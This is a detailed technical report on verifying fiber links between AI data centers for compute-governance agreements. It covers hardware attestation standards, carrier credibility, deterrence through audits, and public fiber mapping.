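Software can add to the total but can't set it back to an earlier value without restarting the router, so a malicious program that starts late can't erase the record of its own start. The random number in step 4 prevents the router from reusing an old quote, since no earlier quote could contain it.

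The identity and attestation keys are separate to prevent a corrupted operating system from forging quotes, a concern that also applies to signed measurements. To prove a device's identity, the identity key has to sign any random number or hash it is given. A corrupted operating system could therefore write a false quote, hash it, and have the identity key sign the hash. The attestation key signs only quotes that the TPM itself has produced. Both certificates name the same serial number, so a corrupted router also can't pass off a healthy router's quote as its own.

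RFC 9684, *A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (Bhandari, Voit and colleagues, 2024), defines the messages that request and return this evidence. With RFC 9683, it gives router manufacturers and operators a common method, so a verifier doesn't need a different one for each brand.

### Limits of the network-device method

Fedorkow and colleagues wrote RFC 9683 mainly for operators who want to check their own equipment. On dark fiber, the operator is the prover and may have a motive to deceive. This matters most for physical security. If someone moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit router, the counterfeit may pass every check, so RFC 9683 advises the owner to physically protect the device. A verifier that doesn't trust the owner would need its own seals or inspections.

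The method also checks software only as it starts. RFC 9683 does not cover continuous checks of a running system, so a router could pass the check and later run altered code in memory. The first program in the chain is another weak point, because no earlier program can check it.

The manufacturer may also be a problem between rival states. It normally vouches for the keys and the software, so a state that distrusts it would gain little from checking either. Fedorkow and colleagues let the verifier's owner decide whose assurances to accept, and they describe local keys that can be installed after inspecting the device in a secure place. Two states could inspect the device and install the keys together. If the prover installed them alone, the verifier couldn't be sure which device held them.

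The most important limit for a carrier's evidence is that a quote covers software and settings, but not readings such as how many wavelengths were lit at noon. Putting a hash of the reading where the random number goes would not authenticate the reading, because whoever requests the quote chooses that number. An operator could hash a false reading, submit the hash as a challenge, and receive a genuine quote that contains it.

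A safer design would use a third key, which the TPM would make available only after approved software had started. That software would sign only readings it had taken itself. Fedorkow and colleagues mention a similar use of the running totals, in which a device releases a decryption key only when the totals have the expected values. The third key is a suggestion, and neither RFC defines it.

### What each piece of equipment can sign

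Data from a server at A first passes through a network adapter, and adapters have some of the best-documented attestation. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which lets one component check another's identity and firmware. Hilland and Henning (2025), in *Updates On SPDM Specifications*, cite an open-source implementation that both sides can use. ISO/IEC has also published the protocol as an international standard, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists support in the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 adapters, among other devices.

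NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* explains how one of these adapters proves what it is running. During manufacturing, NVIDIA stores a certificate in write-protected memory. Each time the adapter starts, its protected hardware and code create two more certificates. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that an update can change, and the other contains a hash of the main firmware. The adapter signs its measurements with the private key for the main firmware's certificate. Customers can also add their own certificate chains, which might help a verifier avoid relying on NVIDIA's alone.

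These signatures cover the adapter's identity, configuration and firmware, but not traffic counts. An adapter also can't observe the optical link, and its packets may be going to the next rack or to data center B. Attested adapters could be more useful for monitoring traffic between servers, where the MIRI prototype's main weakness was that the prover controlled the measuring machines.

RFC 9683 applies directly to routers and switches. Employees of Juniper and Cisco, two large router manufacturers, wrote it with employees of the US National Security Agency, but that doesn't establish which Juniper and Cisco models follow it. A verifier would have to check each model for a TPM, keys installed by the manufacturer, published reference values and the RFC 9684 interface.

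A coherent module plugged into such a router runs its own firmware and may come from a different company. RFC 9683 excludes devices that the user assembles from several vendors' hardware and software, because they need extra coordination. A router with another company's module arguably fits that description, so a valid quote from the router may leave the module's firmware unchecked.

The modules can have their own cryptographic identity. In September 2024, OIF added optional security commands to version 5.3 of CMIS, the interface between modules and their hosts. The router reads the module's certificate, which may be part of a chain of up to four. It then creates a random message and sends the module a hash of it to sign. If the signature matches the certificate, the module holds the right private key, which helps an operator detect counterfeits.

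The module's signature doesn't make its readings trustworthy, because the router supplies the hash. If a module runs at 800 Gbit/s, the router could write "400 Gbit/s" in a record, hash the record and ask the module to sign it. The verifier would then receive a false record with a valid signature from a genuine module. RFC 9683 avoids the same problem by keeping the attestation key separate from the identity key, but these CMIS commands include no equivalent of a TPM quote, which signs measurements held in the TPM itself.

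CMIS 5.3 doesn't provide signed evidence of firmware either. A module can report its firmware version, and some modules let the router read back the image most recently written to storage, but both are unsigned, and the module may be running a different image. OIF has reserved 250 more command numbers for security functions, so it has room to add signed readings. It released CMIS 5.4 in 2026, but the announcement doesn't mention changes to the security commands.

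The controllers in separate transponder shelves and line systems could follow RFC 9683 if they had a TPM and met the RFC's other requirements. The RFC's examples are routers, switches and firewalls, so a verifier should not assume that optical equipment supports it and would again need to check each model. The fiber can't sign anything, so any claim about which strand leads where has to come from a device at one end or from a person.

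### Why link encryption is not attestation

Operators often encrypt long links, and their security features can resemble attestation. For example, Media Access Control security (MACsec) encrypts Ethernet frames between two devices that share a secret key, and lets the receiver detect any changes. When the receiver gets a valid frame, it can confirm that a device with the key sent it.

An outside verifier can't use MACsec frames as evidence. It would need the key to check them, and anyone with the key could also have written them, so they wouldn't convince anyone else. MACsec also doesn't show which firmware either device runs, where the devices are, or how many other links they have. SPDM includes both kinds of protection, and Hilland and Henning list them as separate goals.

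MACsec may soon become more common inside optical modules. In June, OIF (2026) announced a project to describe how 1.6 Tbit/s modules should support it, mainly for the largest cloud companies. A verifier may therefore hear that a link has "secure" modules when "secure" refers only to encryption.

Encryption could still strengthen attestation. If the devices at A and B created their link keys internally, and attested firmware never released them, an undeclared site along the route could pass on the data but not read it. The verifier would have better evidence that the data on those wavelengths was usable only at A and B. However, A could still send a copy to another site over a different link.

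### NASR, an attempt to attest whole paths

Attesting the devices at both ends leaves the route between them unchecked. From 2024, a group at the IETF tried to address this under the name Network Attestation for Secure Routing (NASR), which it changed to Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding in March 2025. Cam-Winget and Iannone (2025), from Cisco and Huawei, proposed a working group in *NASR*, arguing that customers know very little about the equipment that carries their data and have no means to audit it.

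*NASR Use Case and Requirements* (2024), by Liu, Iannone and colleagues at Huawei, Telefónica and China Mobile, includes a use case for leased lines, where a bank or government wants evidence that its data stays on the line it pays for. Another use case is AI training. Some carriers are building training centers to rent out, often far from their customers' own data centers, and the customers worry about sensitive data in transit. This use case covers data sent to one training center, not data exchanged between two sites that train a model together.

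In NASR, the customer specifies properties such as location, manufacturer or security level, and the carrier picks a path through devices that can attest to those properties. As proof of transit, each device creates a cryptographic tag when it processes a packet, and the customer or an auditor compares the tags with the planned path. The tags can travel with the packet or separately.

Tagging packets would work best on routes with many routers. Amplifiers and optical filters don't process packets, so they couldn't add tags. On a dark fiber link, the prover's own routers at the two ends would probably be the only devices that could.

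More basically, proof of transit can show that data passed through certain devices, but not that it went nowhere else. Liu and colleagues report that some potential users also wanted "proof of non-transit", but exclude it from the requirements. If a packet has tags from three devices in the right order, one could infer that it visited no others. That inference assumes all three devices are perfectly secure and behave exactly as expected, and it becomes less reliable as their security gets worse.

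NASR's intended customers may be able to tolerate this limit, because they want to protect their own data and have no reason to send copies elsewhere. But a developer hiding a data center could send tagged packets from A to B for the verifier to see, and untagged packets to an undeclared site C.

NASR had its first formal meeting in July 2024, which was not meant to create a working group. The second, on March 18, 2025, was. The supporters' main example was traffic between Sion and Geneva, where the shortest path crosses France but banking rules require the data to stay in Switzerland. The minutes published by the IETF (2025) give the results of five polls:

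| Statement put to the meeting | Agreed | Disagreed | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants understand the problem | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| The problem is tractable | 47 | 52 | 10 |
| The IETF should be the one to solve it | 84 | 11 | 6 |
| The work needs its own group | 55 | 45 | 7 |
| The draft charter is acceptable | 34 | 57 | 14 |

Most participants thought the problem belonged at the IETF, but a narrow plurality doubted that anyone could solve it, and a clear majority rejected the charter. Some had asked which regulations required this, and whether "path" meant a tunnel or physical links. Others thought a virtual private network or existing IETF work might be enough. Supporters answered that a virtual private network provides no information about the path beneath it, and that the RATS group already had too much to do.

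The IETF's area director nevertheless advised NASR's proponents to do as much as possible within RATS before trying again. The director also asked what NASR could prove and who would implement it. The same questions apply to a scheme for AI links, where the party that would have to install the equipment may not want the evidence to exist.

As of March 2026, the last entry in the IETF's status log for the group, *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)*, was from May 29, 2025 and marked the meeting process as concluded. The proposed design, *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (NASR) Architecture* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), expired in September 2025 without a new version. By March 2026, NASR had led to neither a working group nor a standard that equipment manufacturers could follow.

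### An illustrative record for the A–B link

The scheme below shows how existing techniques could fit together. It is an illustration, and no standard defines it.

Suppose a carrier runs all the optical equipment on the A–B link. At each end, one terminal holds the 40 transponders and has a TPM. Approved software reads the transponders every hour and signs the results with a key that only it can use. The terminals also challenge each other over every wavelength, so each can record the serial number of the terminal that answered. RFC 9683 describes such mutual checks between routers but doesn't work out the details.

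At the end of March, each terminal signs a record for the verifier:

| Field | Record from A | Record from B |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 1–31 | March 1–31 |
| Verifier's random number | 7F3A… | C215… |
| Terminal's serial number | 4471 | 2093 |
| Software release and quote | 8.2, quote attached | 8.2, quote attached |
| Site, as entered by the carrier | Data center A | Data center B |
| Fiber pairs, as entered by the carrier | 17 and 18 | 17 and 18 |
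| Terminal that answered at the far end | 2093, on all 40 wavelengths | 4471, on all 40 wavelengths |
| Wavelengths lit on March 31 | 40 at 800 Gbit/s | 40 at 800 Gbit/s |
| Lit capacity each way | 32 Tbit/s | 32 Tbit/s |
| Changes during the month | 4 wavelengths off on March 12, 02:10–05:40 | 4 wavelengths off on March 12, 02:10–05:40 |
| Data sent | 1,674 PB | 402 PB |
| Data received | 402 PB | 1,674 PB |
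| Final total of the hourly log | 91BE… | 3D08… |

The data fields can be filled in only if the terminals count packets. In this example, traffic from A to B averaged 5 Tbit/s, about 16% of lit capacity.

The verifier first checks each record separately. It confirms that the serial numbers belong to the terminals it expects, that the random numbers are the ones it sent, and that the quotes match the manufacturer's hashes for release 8.2. It also recomputes the final total from the 744 hourly readings.

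The log total works like the running total in a TPM. If each terminal also sends its current total to the verifier once a day, nobody can later rewrite the reading for March 12 without contradicting 20 totals that the verifier already has. Without the daily totals, the random number would show only that the terminal signed the record after the verifier sent the challenge at the end of the month.

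Then the verifier compares the two records. Each should include the other's serial number, and the wavelengths, data rates and interruptions should match. A few seconds' difference in the times is probably due to the clocks. The amount of data A sent should roughly equal the amount B received, apart from losses and packets in transit when the month ended.

The verifier could use a mismatch to decide where to look. If A reported 40 lit wavelengths and B only 38, an optical switch along the route might be sending the other two to another site. Those two would have 1.6 Tbit/s of capacity, enough for joint training. A failed transponder at B could also explain the mismatch, and the carrier's repair records should show the failure.

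### What a match would leave unproved

Some of the fields are measurements, and others are text that a person typed. The signature protects both from later changes, but it doesn't make the text true. Suppose a technician at each end plugs fiber pair 23 into the port labeled 17. The terminals measure the light on pair 23 correctly and sign the result, and the two records agree. The verifier has accurate readings from genuine devices, but the records misidentify the fiber. The verifier may also believe that pair 23 is dark.

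The site field has the same weakness. If the carrier installed terminal 2093 at site C, 20 km beyond B, but entered "Data center B", every check above would still pass. Fedorkow and colleagues explicitly do not cover location or connectivity in their attestation method. A delay test would probably be too imprecise to reveal the extra distance.

Even with accurate labels, the match would cover only the wavelengths that end at these two terminals. A second carrier's link from A to C would not appear in either record. The traffic totals wouldn't show what the data was for, and the quotes wouldn't rule out changes to the software after startup.

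An inspector could resolve some of these doubts by visiting both sites, reading the serial numbers, and tracing the strands from the terminals to where they leave each building. Seals on the terminals and connectors would make later changes easier to notice. Outside the buildings, the verifier would still depend on the carrier's account of where the strands go.

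## When could a carrier be believed?

A regulator could usually believe a carrier that it can audit and punish, provided that someone checks the carrier's records against the fiber itself. A rival state has much less reason to believe the same carrier, because it cannot audit or punish the carrier, and the carrier's own government may be able to order it to lie. A carrier's statements would probably be weak evidence between rival states unless both states measured the link together.

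### Records, equipment and staff

A carrier is a separate company from the AI developer, and it records what it sells so that it can bill customers and make repairs. It creates most of these records before anyone asks about AI, and a false claim would have to match all of them.

Suppose the developer asks the carrier to report one fiber pair on the invented A–B link instead of two. The carrier would have to remove two strands from the order, the route drawings and the handover tests. It would also have to explain why the customer pays for four strands and rents hut space for two sets of amplifiers. If a digger once cut the cable, the repair crew and the digger's insurer may both have records of the missing strands. The payments also appear in the developer's accounts. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that governments track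 large payments for AI hardware, and the same method could work for fiber. They warn that a cheater could hide the payments behind shell companies.

Carrier records are most useful as evidence about the past. They can show that a link existed two years ago, before any verifier had a device on it. They are weaker evidence of which links exist now, especially for dark fiber, and they contain honest mistakes.

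Equipment shows the present state of a link, whatever the order says, but only for the fiber that someone has connected to it.

Staff can explain why the records and the readings disagree. A technician may remember splicing a second cable into a building, or a manager's instruction to leave one off the drawings. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up, but say the results depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Involving a carrier should help, because falsifying a record would then take accomplices in a second company, whose employees have less reason to protect the AI developer.

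Money can further weaken employees' loyalty. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. However, a crew that splices four fiber strands in a field may not know what they are for, so many carrier employees could confirm a route but not its purpose.

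### Large customers and partners

The companies under inspection are among the carriers' most valuable customers, and a single contract can be worth more than a billion dollars. A carrier that embarrassed such a customer might lose the next contract.

A carrier could please its customer without lying outright. It might report the endpoint listed on the order even though its technicians know that the link continues to another building, or it might take months to answer a question. A verifier would do better to ask narrow questions with deadlines, such as "Which buildings do these four strands enter, and who last checked?"

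Carriers would be under the most pressure to keep quiet if reporting were voluntary, because a developer could then move its business to a carrier that didn't report. Requiring every carrier to report would remove that option, at least within one country.

Some carriers also have partners in the AI industry. Zayo, for example, has a fiber program with Nvidia. Data Center Frontier reports that Nvidia also announced investments of $2 billion each in Coherent and Lumentum, which make lasers and other optical parts. A verifier that received matching evidence from Zayo's records and from equipment with Coherent's parts should know that both companies do business with Nvidia, although these investments are not evidence that Nvidia could change what a module reports.

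### Carriers under state control

US regulators had to decide whether they could believe China Telecom (Americas), the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier. In 2007 the company gave US authorities a letter of assurance, a set of promises on which its license partly depended. The Department of Justice monitored compliance, and in April 2020 it and other agencies recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) revoke the license. *Team Telecom Advice to FCC to Bar China Telecom From US* (2020), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the monitoring had revealed breaches of at least two of the letter's five provisions. Those two required the company to protect its US records from unauthorized access and to report material changes in its services.

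The agencies also accused the company of misstating where it stored those records, according to Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom’s Authorizations*. A verifier that relied on a carrier's records would need such statements to be true. The Department of Justice reported that the agencies had concluded that additional terms could not reduce the risk enough.

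The FCC revoked the license in 2021. JURIST's *US appeals court rejects China state-owned company’s challenge to FCC revocation* (2022) reports the FCC's finding that the Chinese government would very likely be able to force the company to comply with requests, without adequate review by independent courts. The federal appeals court in Washington let the decision stand. Edwards (2023), a judge writing for the court, notes that the FCC decided after two rounds of written submissions and one round of public comments.

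The FCC's objections concerned both state control and honesty. It also raised both against Pacific Networks, according to the D.C. Circuit (2023), and against China Unicom's US subsidiary. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit accepted the company's lack of candor as an alternative ground for revocation. A verifier should also assess control and honesty separately, because a state could order even a carrier with an honest record to lie, and a private carrier could lie without such an order.

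The suspicion has continued since the revocations. *Stranger Pings* (2026), an investigation by the US Congress's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that the US subsidiaries of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom are "not truly independent" of their parent companies. All three failed to cooperate voluntarily, so the committee subpoenaed them and interviewed their staff.

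These are American findings about a rival's companies, and Chinese commentators reject them. *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's *Global Times*, quotes experts who call the accusations politicized and without factual basis. China could also doubt American carriers because, although Verizon and Lumen are privately owned, US law can require carriers to assist with surveillance and keep it secret.

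### Hacked networks and outside suppliers

An honest carrier can still give false evidence if someone else has altered its systems. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published an advisory about hackers working for the Chinese state, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025). The campaign dates from at least 2021 and overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. The hackers targeted the large routers at the core of carriers' networks. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, says they often changed the routers' firmware and settings to avoid detection and keep their access. Some of their actions could appear in the logs as coming from inside the network.

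The Salt Typhoon intrusions reached at least nine major US providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). A regulator would ask these companies about AI links. Gallagher also reports that a study for CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks in June 2022, and that the agency withheld the study for four years. The FBI counted more than 80 affected countries, according to ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations*.

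The advisory describes the hackers' purpose as espionage, and no public evidence shows that they falsified records of fiber or capacity. But a state that could change a carrier's router settings might also be able to change the carrier's inventory of links. It could at least read the inventory, which would show where a rival's AI sites connect. If a verifier found a record that the carrier itself had falsified, the carrier could blame hackers, and the verifier might be unable to disprove the claim.

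The carrier could make its link records more credible by sending the verifier a daily hash of them, as the terminals in the signed A–B example did with their logs. It could also keep a copy off its network, such as the original signed orders on paper. Neither precaution would expose an entry that was false from the start.

Suppliers have similar power over the evidence. An equipment maker that signs firmware updates could install software that reports false measurements at both ends of a link. A maintenance firm with remote access could change a terminal's site name or settings. The construction firm due to repair Rod Beck's network, for instance, would probably have known the network's splices better than Beck did.

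Security chips reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Baker and colleagues cite a hardware expert who said that researchers had broken every specialized security module they got hold of. They also mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module in 2020, despite its high security certification. The signed A–B record in the previous section depends on the same general kind of chip.

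### A regulator and a rival state

A domestic regulator can demand a carrier's records, question its staff and inspect its huts. If it catches the carrier lying, it can impose penalties, and the China Unicom ruling shows that a carrier can lose its license for dishonesty. A carrier that lies to keep one customer's business therefore risks its right to operate.

Regulators' power over carriers has limits. US authorities took 13 years after China Telecom's letter of assurance to recommend revoking its authorization. The Select Committee on the CCP found that the FCC could restrict what the Chinese companies sold but not remove their equipment. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the companies also kept data center space and connections to other networks. The threat of revocation is less credible against the largest carriers,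 because a regulator could hardly shut down Verizon, on which millions of people depend. Frequent audits and smaller penalties would probably influence them more.

Now suppose that A and B are in one country and the verifier is a rival state. The rival can't subpoena or fine the carrier. The host government could order the carrier to falsify its records and could protect it from consequences at home. The rival should therefore treat the carrier's statement as the host government's own.

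That statement would still have some value. To support a lie, the host government would have to involve the carrier's staff, keep the carrier's records consistent with the developer's, and prevent leaks from both. Each additional person and document gives the rival's intelligence agencies another chance to find a contradiction. But if they found none, that would be weak evidence of honesty.

The US and China, the two most relevant countries, have largely excluded each other's carriers, which might otherwise seem better witnesses than domestic ones. The US denied or revoked the three Chinese companies' licenses, and the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says China does not let US carriers in. An agreement could make an exception, perhaps for a carrier from a neutral country, but the host would then have to let a foreign company operate equipment on some of its most sensitive links.

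### When two witnesses count as two

Two witnesses are independent if no single error, order or intrusion could make both wrong in the same way. Suppose each of two carriers has a 10% chance of misreporting where a link ends. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If both copy their answers from a route database that is wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong at least 5% of the time. If ten more carriers used the same database, all twelve would still be wrong at least 5% of the time.

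Documents within one company have the same problem. If a clerk enters "Data center B" in the order system, software may copy the name to the invoice, the route drawing, the terminal's site field and the trail trace identifier. The verifier would then have five matching records that all depend on the clerk's entry. An OTDR trace adds new evidence because someone measured the fiber, although the file's name may come from the same entry. For each document, the verifier should ask who created it and what that person looked at.

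| Two pieces of evidence | What could make both wrong |
|---|---|
| Invoice and route drawing from one order system | One mistaken entry |
| Records of carriers X and Y, where X leases fiber from Y | A mistake by Y that X copied |
| Readings from two terminals by the same maker | A fault or hidden function in the firmware |
| Statements by two carriers in one country | A government order |
| Logs of two carriers whose networks trust each other | One intruder with access to both |
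| A carrier's measurement and an inspector's, taken at the same connector | Someone connected the wrong fiber |

Salt Typhoon shows that the fifth row is more than theoretical. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say the hackers used trusted connections between providers to move from one network into another.

Having a different carrier run the terminal at each end of a link would help against a dishonest or careless company, because neither carrier could enter the other's readings. However, both might want the same developer's business, and under a treaty both would answer to the same government. The developer should not be the only one choosing the carriers, since it could pick two that rely on each other's records.

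Equipment from different makers would protect against a fault in one maker's firmware. But two brands may use the same chip or software library, so the verifier would need a list of components as well as brand names.

An independent auditor could check the carrier's records by picking orders at random, following the payments, and visiting the sites to see where the strands enter. The auditor should also start with fiber in a building and look for the order, because checking only the listed orders would miss any that someone left off. If the carrier chose and paid the auditor, it would have some influence over the result, so a regulator might appoint the auditor and charge all carriers a fee to pay for the audits.

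### Measuring the link together

Rival states could reduce their dependence on the carrier by attending the measurement. At a hut on the A–B route, for example, a passive splitter could send a small share of the light to two spectrum monitors, one supplied by each state. If the monitors showed different numbers of wavelengths, both states would see the discrepancy at once. The splitter contains no software, so both states could inspect it fairly easily.

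The host would worry that the visiting state's monitor could spy on the data, and the visitor would worry that the host had tampered with the monitor. For monitoring devices in AI data centers, Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, open design that both sides vet. The host could scan the devices and take apart a random sample, and the visitor could use enclosures that reveal tampering. Host representatives would accompany the inspectors throughout, as they do in nuclear arms control. The same rules could apply in an amplifier hut.

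The carrier would then supply access, drawings and an explanation of which strand is which. The states could check some of that explanation during the visit by turning off one wavelength at A and watching it disappear at the hut and at B. This would show that the wavelength passed through both places that day, but not whether someone reconnected the fiber after the inspectors left.

### Could imperfect witnesses deter cheating?

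A witness that misses some violations may still deter cheating. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) studies this possibility for cryptographic protocols, in which parties who don't trust each other compute a result together. Earlier work mostly assumed that participants either followed the rules while trying to learn extra information, or would break any rule regardless of the consequences. Aumann and Lindell add a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. They think many companies and governments behave this way.

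The protocols guarantee that if a cheating strategy would succeed with probability p, the honest parties will detect it with probability at least ε × p, where ε is called the deterrence factor. The guarantee allows some cheating to succeed.

Suppose a carrier has 100 link records, one of them false, and an auditor checks 20 at random every quarter. If the auditor always recognizes the false record when checking it, the auditor has a 20% chance of catching it in one quarter and a 59% chance over a year.

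Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. Let G be the cheater's gain and L its loss if caught. If it keeps the gain even when caught, cheating has a negative expected value only when:

ε × L > G

With a 20% chance of detection, the loss would have to be more than five times the gain. With a 59% chance, 1.7 times would be enough. If detection also took away the gain, the required loss would fall to four times the gain at 20% and 0.7 times at 59%.

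Under Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition, a cheater who is caught learns nothing. They compare the weaker alternative to letting a bank robber keep the money. A hidden training run may resemble the weaker case, because if the audit finds the false record after the run is over, the developer already has the model. An audit that could detect the link within weeks would therefore deter more than an equally thorough one a year later.

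Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Three independent checks that each have a 30% chance of finding a false link would together have a 66% chance. Wasil and colleagues make the same argument for combining imperfect verification methods. But if all three checks depend on one database, the combined chance may be little higher than 30%.

In an earlier version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell point out that someone who cheats in one run out of 100 can't be caught more than 1% of the time. Similarly, if a developer lit extra wavelengths on only one day in 100, a surprise inspection on a random day would almost certainly miss them. A signed hourly log would show them if it covered the right fiber.

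Unlike Aumann and Lindell's cryptographic protocols, which flag a party only if it cheated, carrier records can produce false alarms. A mismatch in the records may come from a failed transponder or a typing error. If 2% of 1,000 honest links produced a mismatch each year and one other link was false, the verifier would have 21 mismatches to explain, only one of them caused by cheating. A cheater could expect to pass off its mismatch as another error. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, for instance by requiring the repair ticket within two days and allowing a site visit if there was none.

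Deterrence also depends on who bears the loss. A carrier that lies to a domestic regulator gains a customer's goodwill but could face penalties and possibly lose its license, so even a modest chance of detection might deter it. Under a treaty, the host government would decide whether to cheat, and it would mainly lose the other side's cooperation. It might accept that loss if it expected a decisive advantage from one training run or already planned to leave the agreement.

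## How would a verifier find links that no carrier reports?

The verifier would have to start from the data centers instead of the carriers' lists. An inspector who has found every cable that enters a building can ask where each one goes, whoever owns it. Permits, maps and purchase records can help an inspector decide where to look, but they don't provide a complete list, even together. Inspections help only at sites the verifier already knows about.

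### Why checking the listed links is not enough

Suppose carriers attest to 200 links between AI data centers and one attestation is false. Each month, the verifier picks 20 of the links at random and checks them against the fiber. If a check always exposes a false attestation, the verifier has a 10% chance of finding the false one in any one month. If it stays false all year, the chance of finding it over 12 independent rounds is about 72% (1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>).

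The verifier could instead work through the list without repeating a link, which would cover all 200 in ten months. But the prover would then know that a link the verifier had just checked would not be checked again until the next cycle. A few repeat checks each month would remove that certainty.

Neither method can find an unlisted link, because the verifier draws only from the list. Even if it checked all 200 listed links every day, it would not find an unlisted one. Attestations for the listed links provide no evidence about any others, which is known as the completeness problem.

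Baker and colleagues split the search for undeclared computing into two parts. One is to account for everything that known AI data centers do, and the other is to make sure that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. An unlisted link can matter to both. If the verifier misses a link between the hypothetical sites A and B, it may mistake one training run for two smaller ones. A link from A to an undeclared site C may be the best available clue that C exists.

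An inspector at A could find either of these links. A link between two undeclared sites has no inspector at either end, so the verifier would first have to find one of the buildings, perhaps from satellite images or intelligence.

### Links outside carrier records

Most of the links in this table have ordinary uses. They matter here because carriers' records would not show them, or would not show both ends.

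| Kind of link | Why a carrier may not report it | Who else may have evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber the developer owns | No carrier sold it | Permit offices, builders, owners of ducts and land |
| Short private route | It may cross only the developer's own land | Architects, builders, inspectors |
| Link abroad or across a border | The carrier answers to another government | Partner governments, agencies that license cable landings |
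| Radio, laser or satellite link | It uses no fiber | Agencies that license radio spectrum, inspectors |
| Ordinary internet service | The provider sees an internet connection, not a link between two sites | Whoever counts or records traffic at the site |

Developer-owned fiber is probably the largest gap in carriers' reports, measured by capacity. Mauldin reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta invest in new land routes and submarine cables, largely to connect their own sites. Radio links and ordinary internet service usually carry much less data than dedicated fiber, so they matter mainly for training methods that exchange little of it.

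Submarine cables are the best documented kind of link, at least in the United States. The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires certain license holders to report every year who owns a cable system and how it operates. They must also file a one-time report of how many entities own or run its terminal equipment, which the FCC (2026) defines to include transponders. According to PolicyRisk's *Information Collections Being Reviewed by the Federal Communications Commission*, companies must identify the fiber pairs or spectrum they sell, lease or buy, along with the landing points and the entity that manages them.

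The 133 responding companies are expected to spend a total of 2,793 hours a year on the report, or 21 hours each. A similar report on land links between AI sites might therefore be manageable, although land networks have many more routes and owners.

The filing manual from the FCC (2026) also requires companies to certify that each report is accurate and complete. That gives the regulator grounds to punish a company that leaves out a fiber pair, but doesn't help it discover the omission. The reports also identify where a cable comes ashore, which may be far from the data center that uses it.

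### A fiber map built from public records

In the 2010s, researchers showed how much an outsider can learn about fiber on land. Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), in *InterTubes*, mapped the long-distance fiber of 20 US network companies in four steps:

1. They began with nine companies whose published maps showed exactly where their fiber ran.
2. They checked these routes against public records, including right-of-way documents, environmental impact statements and contracts for fiber use. The records also revealed which companies shared a conduit, the buried tube that holds the cables.
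3. They added 11 companies whose maps showed which cities they connected but not the route between them. They provisionally placed each of these links along the nearest known right-of-way, such as a road or railroad.
4. They went back to the public records to confirm or correct the new routes.

For instance, Sprint's map showed a link between Los Angeles and San Francisco but not the path it took. A web search for the two cities, the names of two carriers and the abbreviation "IRU" turned up a government filing showing that Sprint, AT&T and three other companies shared the route.

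The finished map had 273 cities and 542 conduits, which carried 2,411 links. Almost 90% of the conduits held links from at least two of the 20 companies, and 12 conduits held links from more than 17.

Durairajan and colleagues say that the map is incomplete. They compared it with 4.9 million traceroutes, which list the routers a packet passes on its way across the internet. The map showed 18 companies in the conduit between Portland and Seattle, and the traceroutes suggested 13 more. Most of those 13 must have been outside the 20 companies that the study covered.

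A later study, *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018), reports that the exact path was unknown for only about 6% of the links in the dataset, but these were mostly long east–west links and made up a third of the total fiber miles. A verifier who judged such a map by the percentage of links it located would overestimate how much of the fiber it covered.

The same method could find many of the routes that AI developers use, but it would be less useful for identifying their links. A conduit with 18 tenants could contain a developer's fiber without any public record. The map also leaves out short private routes, because it counts a link as long-haul only if it is at least 30 miles (48 km) long, connects cities of at least 100,000 people, or serves at least two providers. A developer's own 20 km cable between two rural campuses would meet none of these conditions.

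### Newer maps and official registers

More recent maps are broader and easier to update. *iGDB* (2022) describes a database that links physical infrastructure to the internet's logical structure and automatically collects new snapshots of its sources. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) uses the International Telecommunication Union's map of land-based fiber to judge which places around the world could take over AI work from elsewhere. This requires knowing only whether a network reaches a place, not which strands connect two particular buildings.

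Traceroutes are little help with private links because they don't reveal the physical path and they miss routers inside those links, according to *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025). The paper instead tries to reconstruct cloud companies' routes from iGDB, based on the hypothesis that conduits are often shared even when Amazon or Google owns the fiber. If that is right, a conduit owner may know about a cable that no carrier sold.

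Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, tested what public data can reveal about shared physical routes. They wanted to help customers who buy a backup connection and don't know that it runs through the same trench or building as the main one. A verifier is also trying to learn where fiber runs without seeing the carriers' records.

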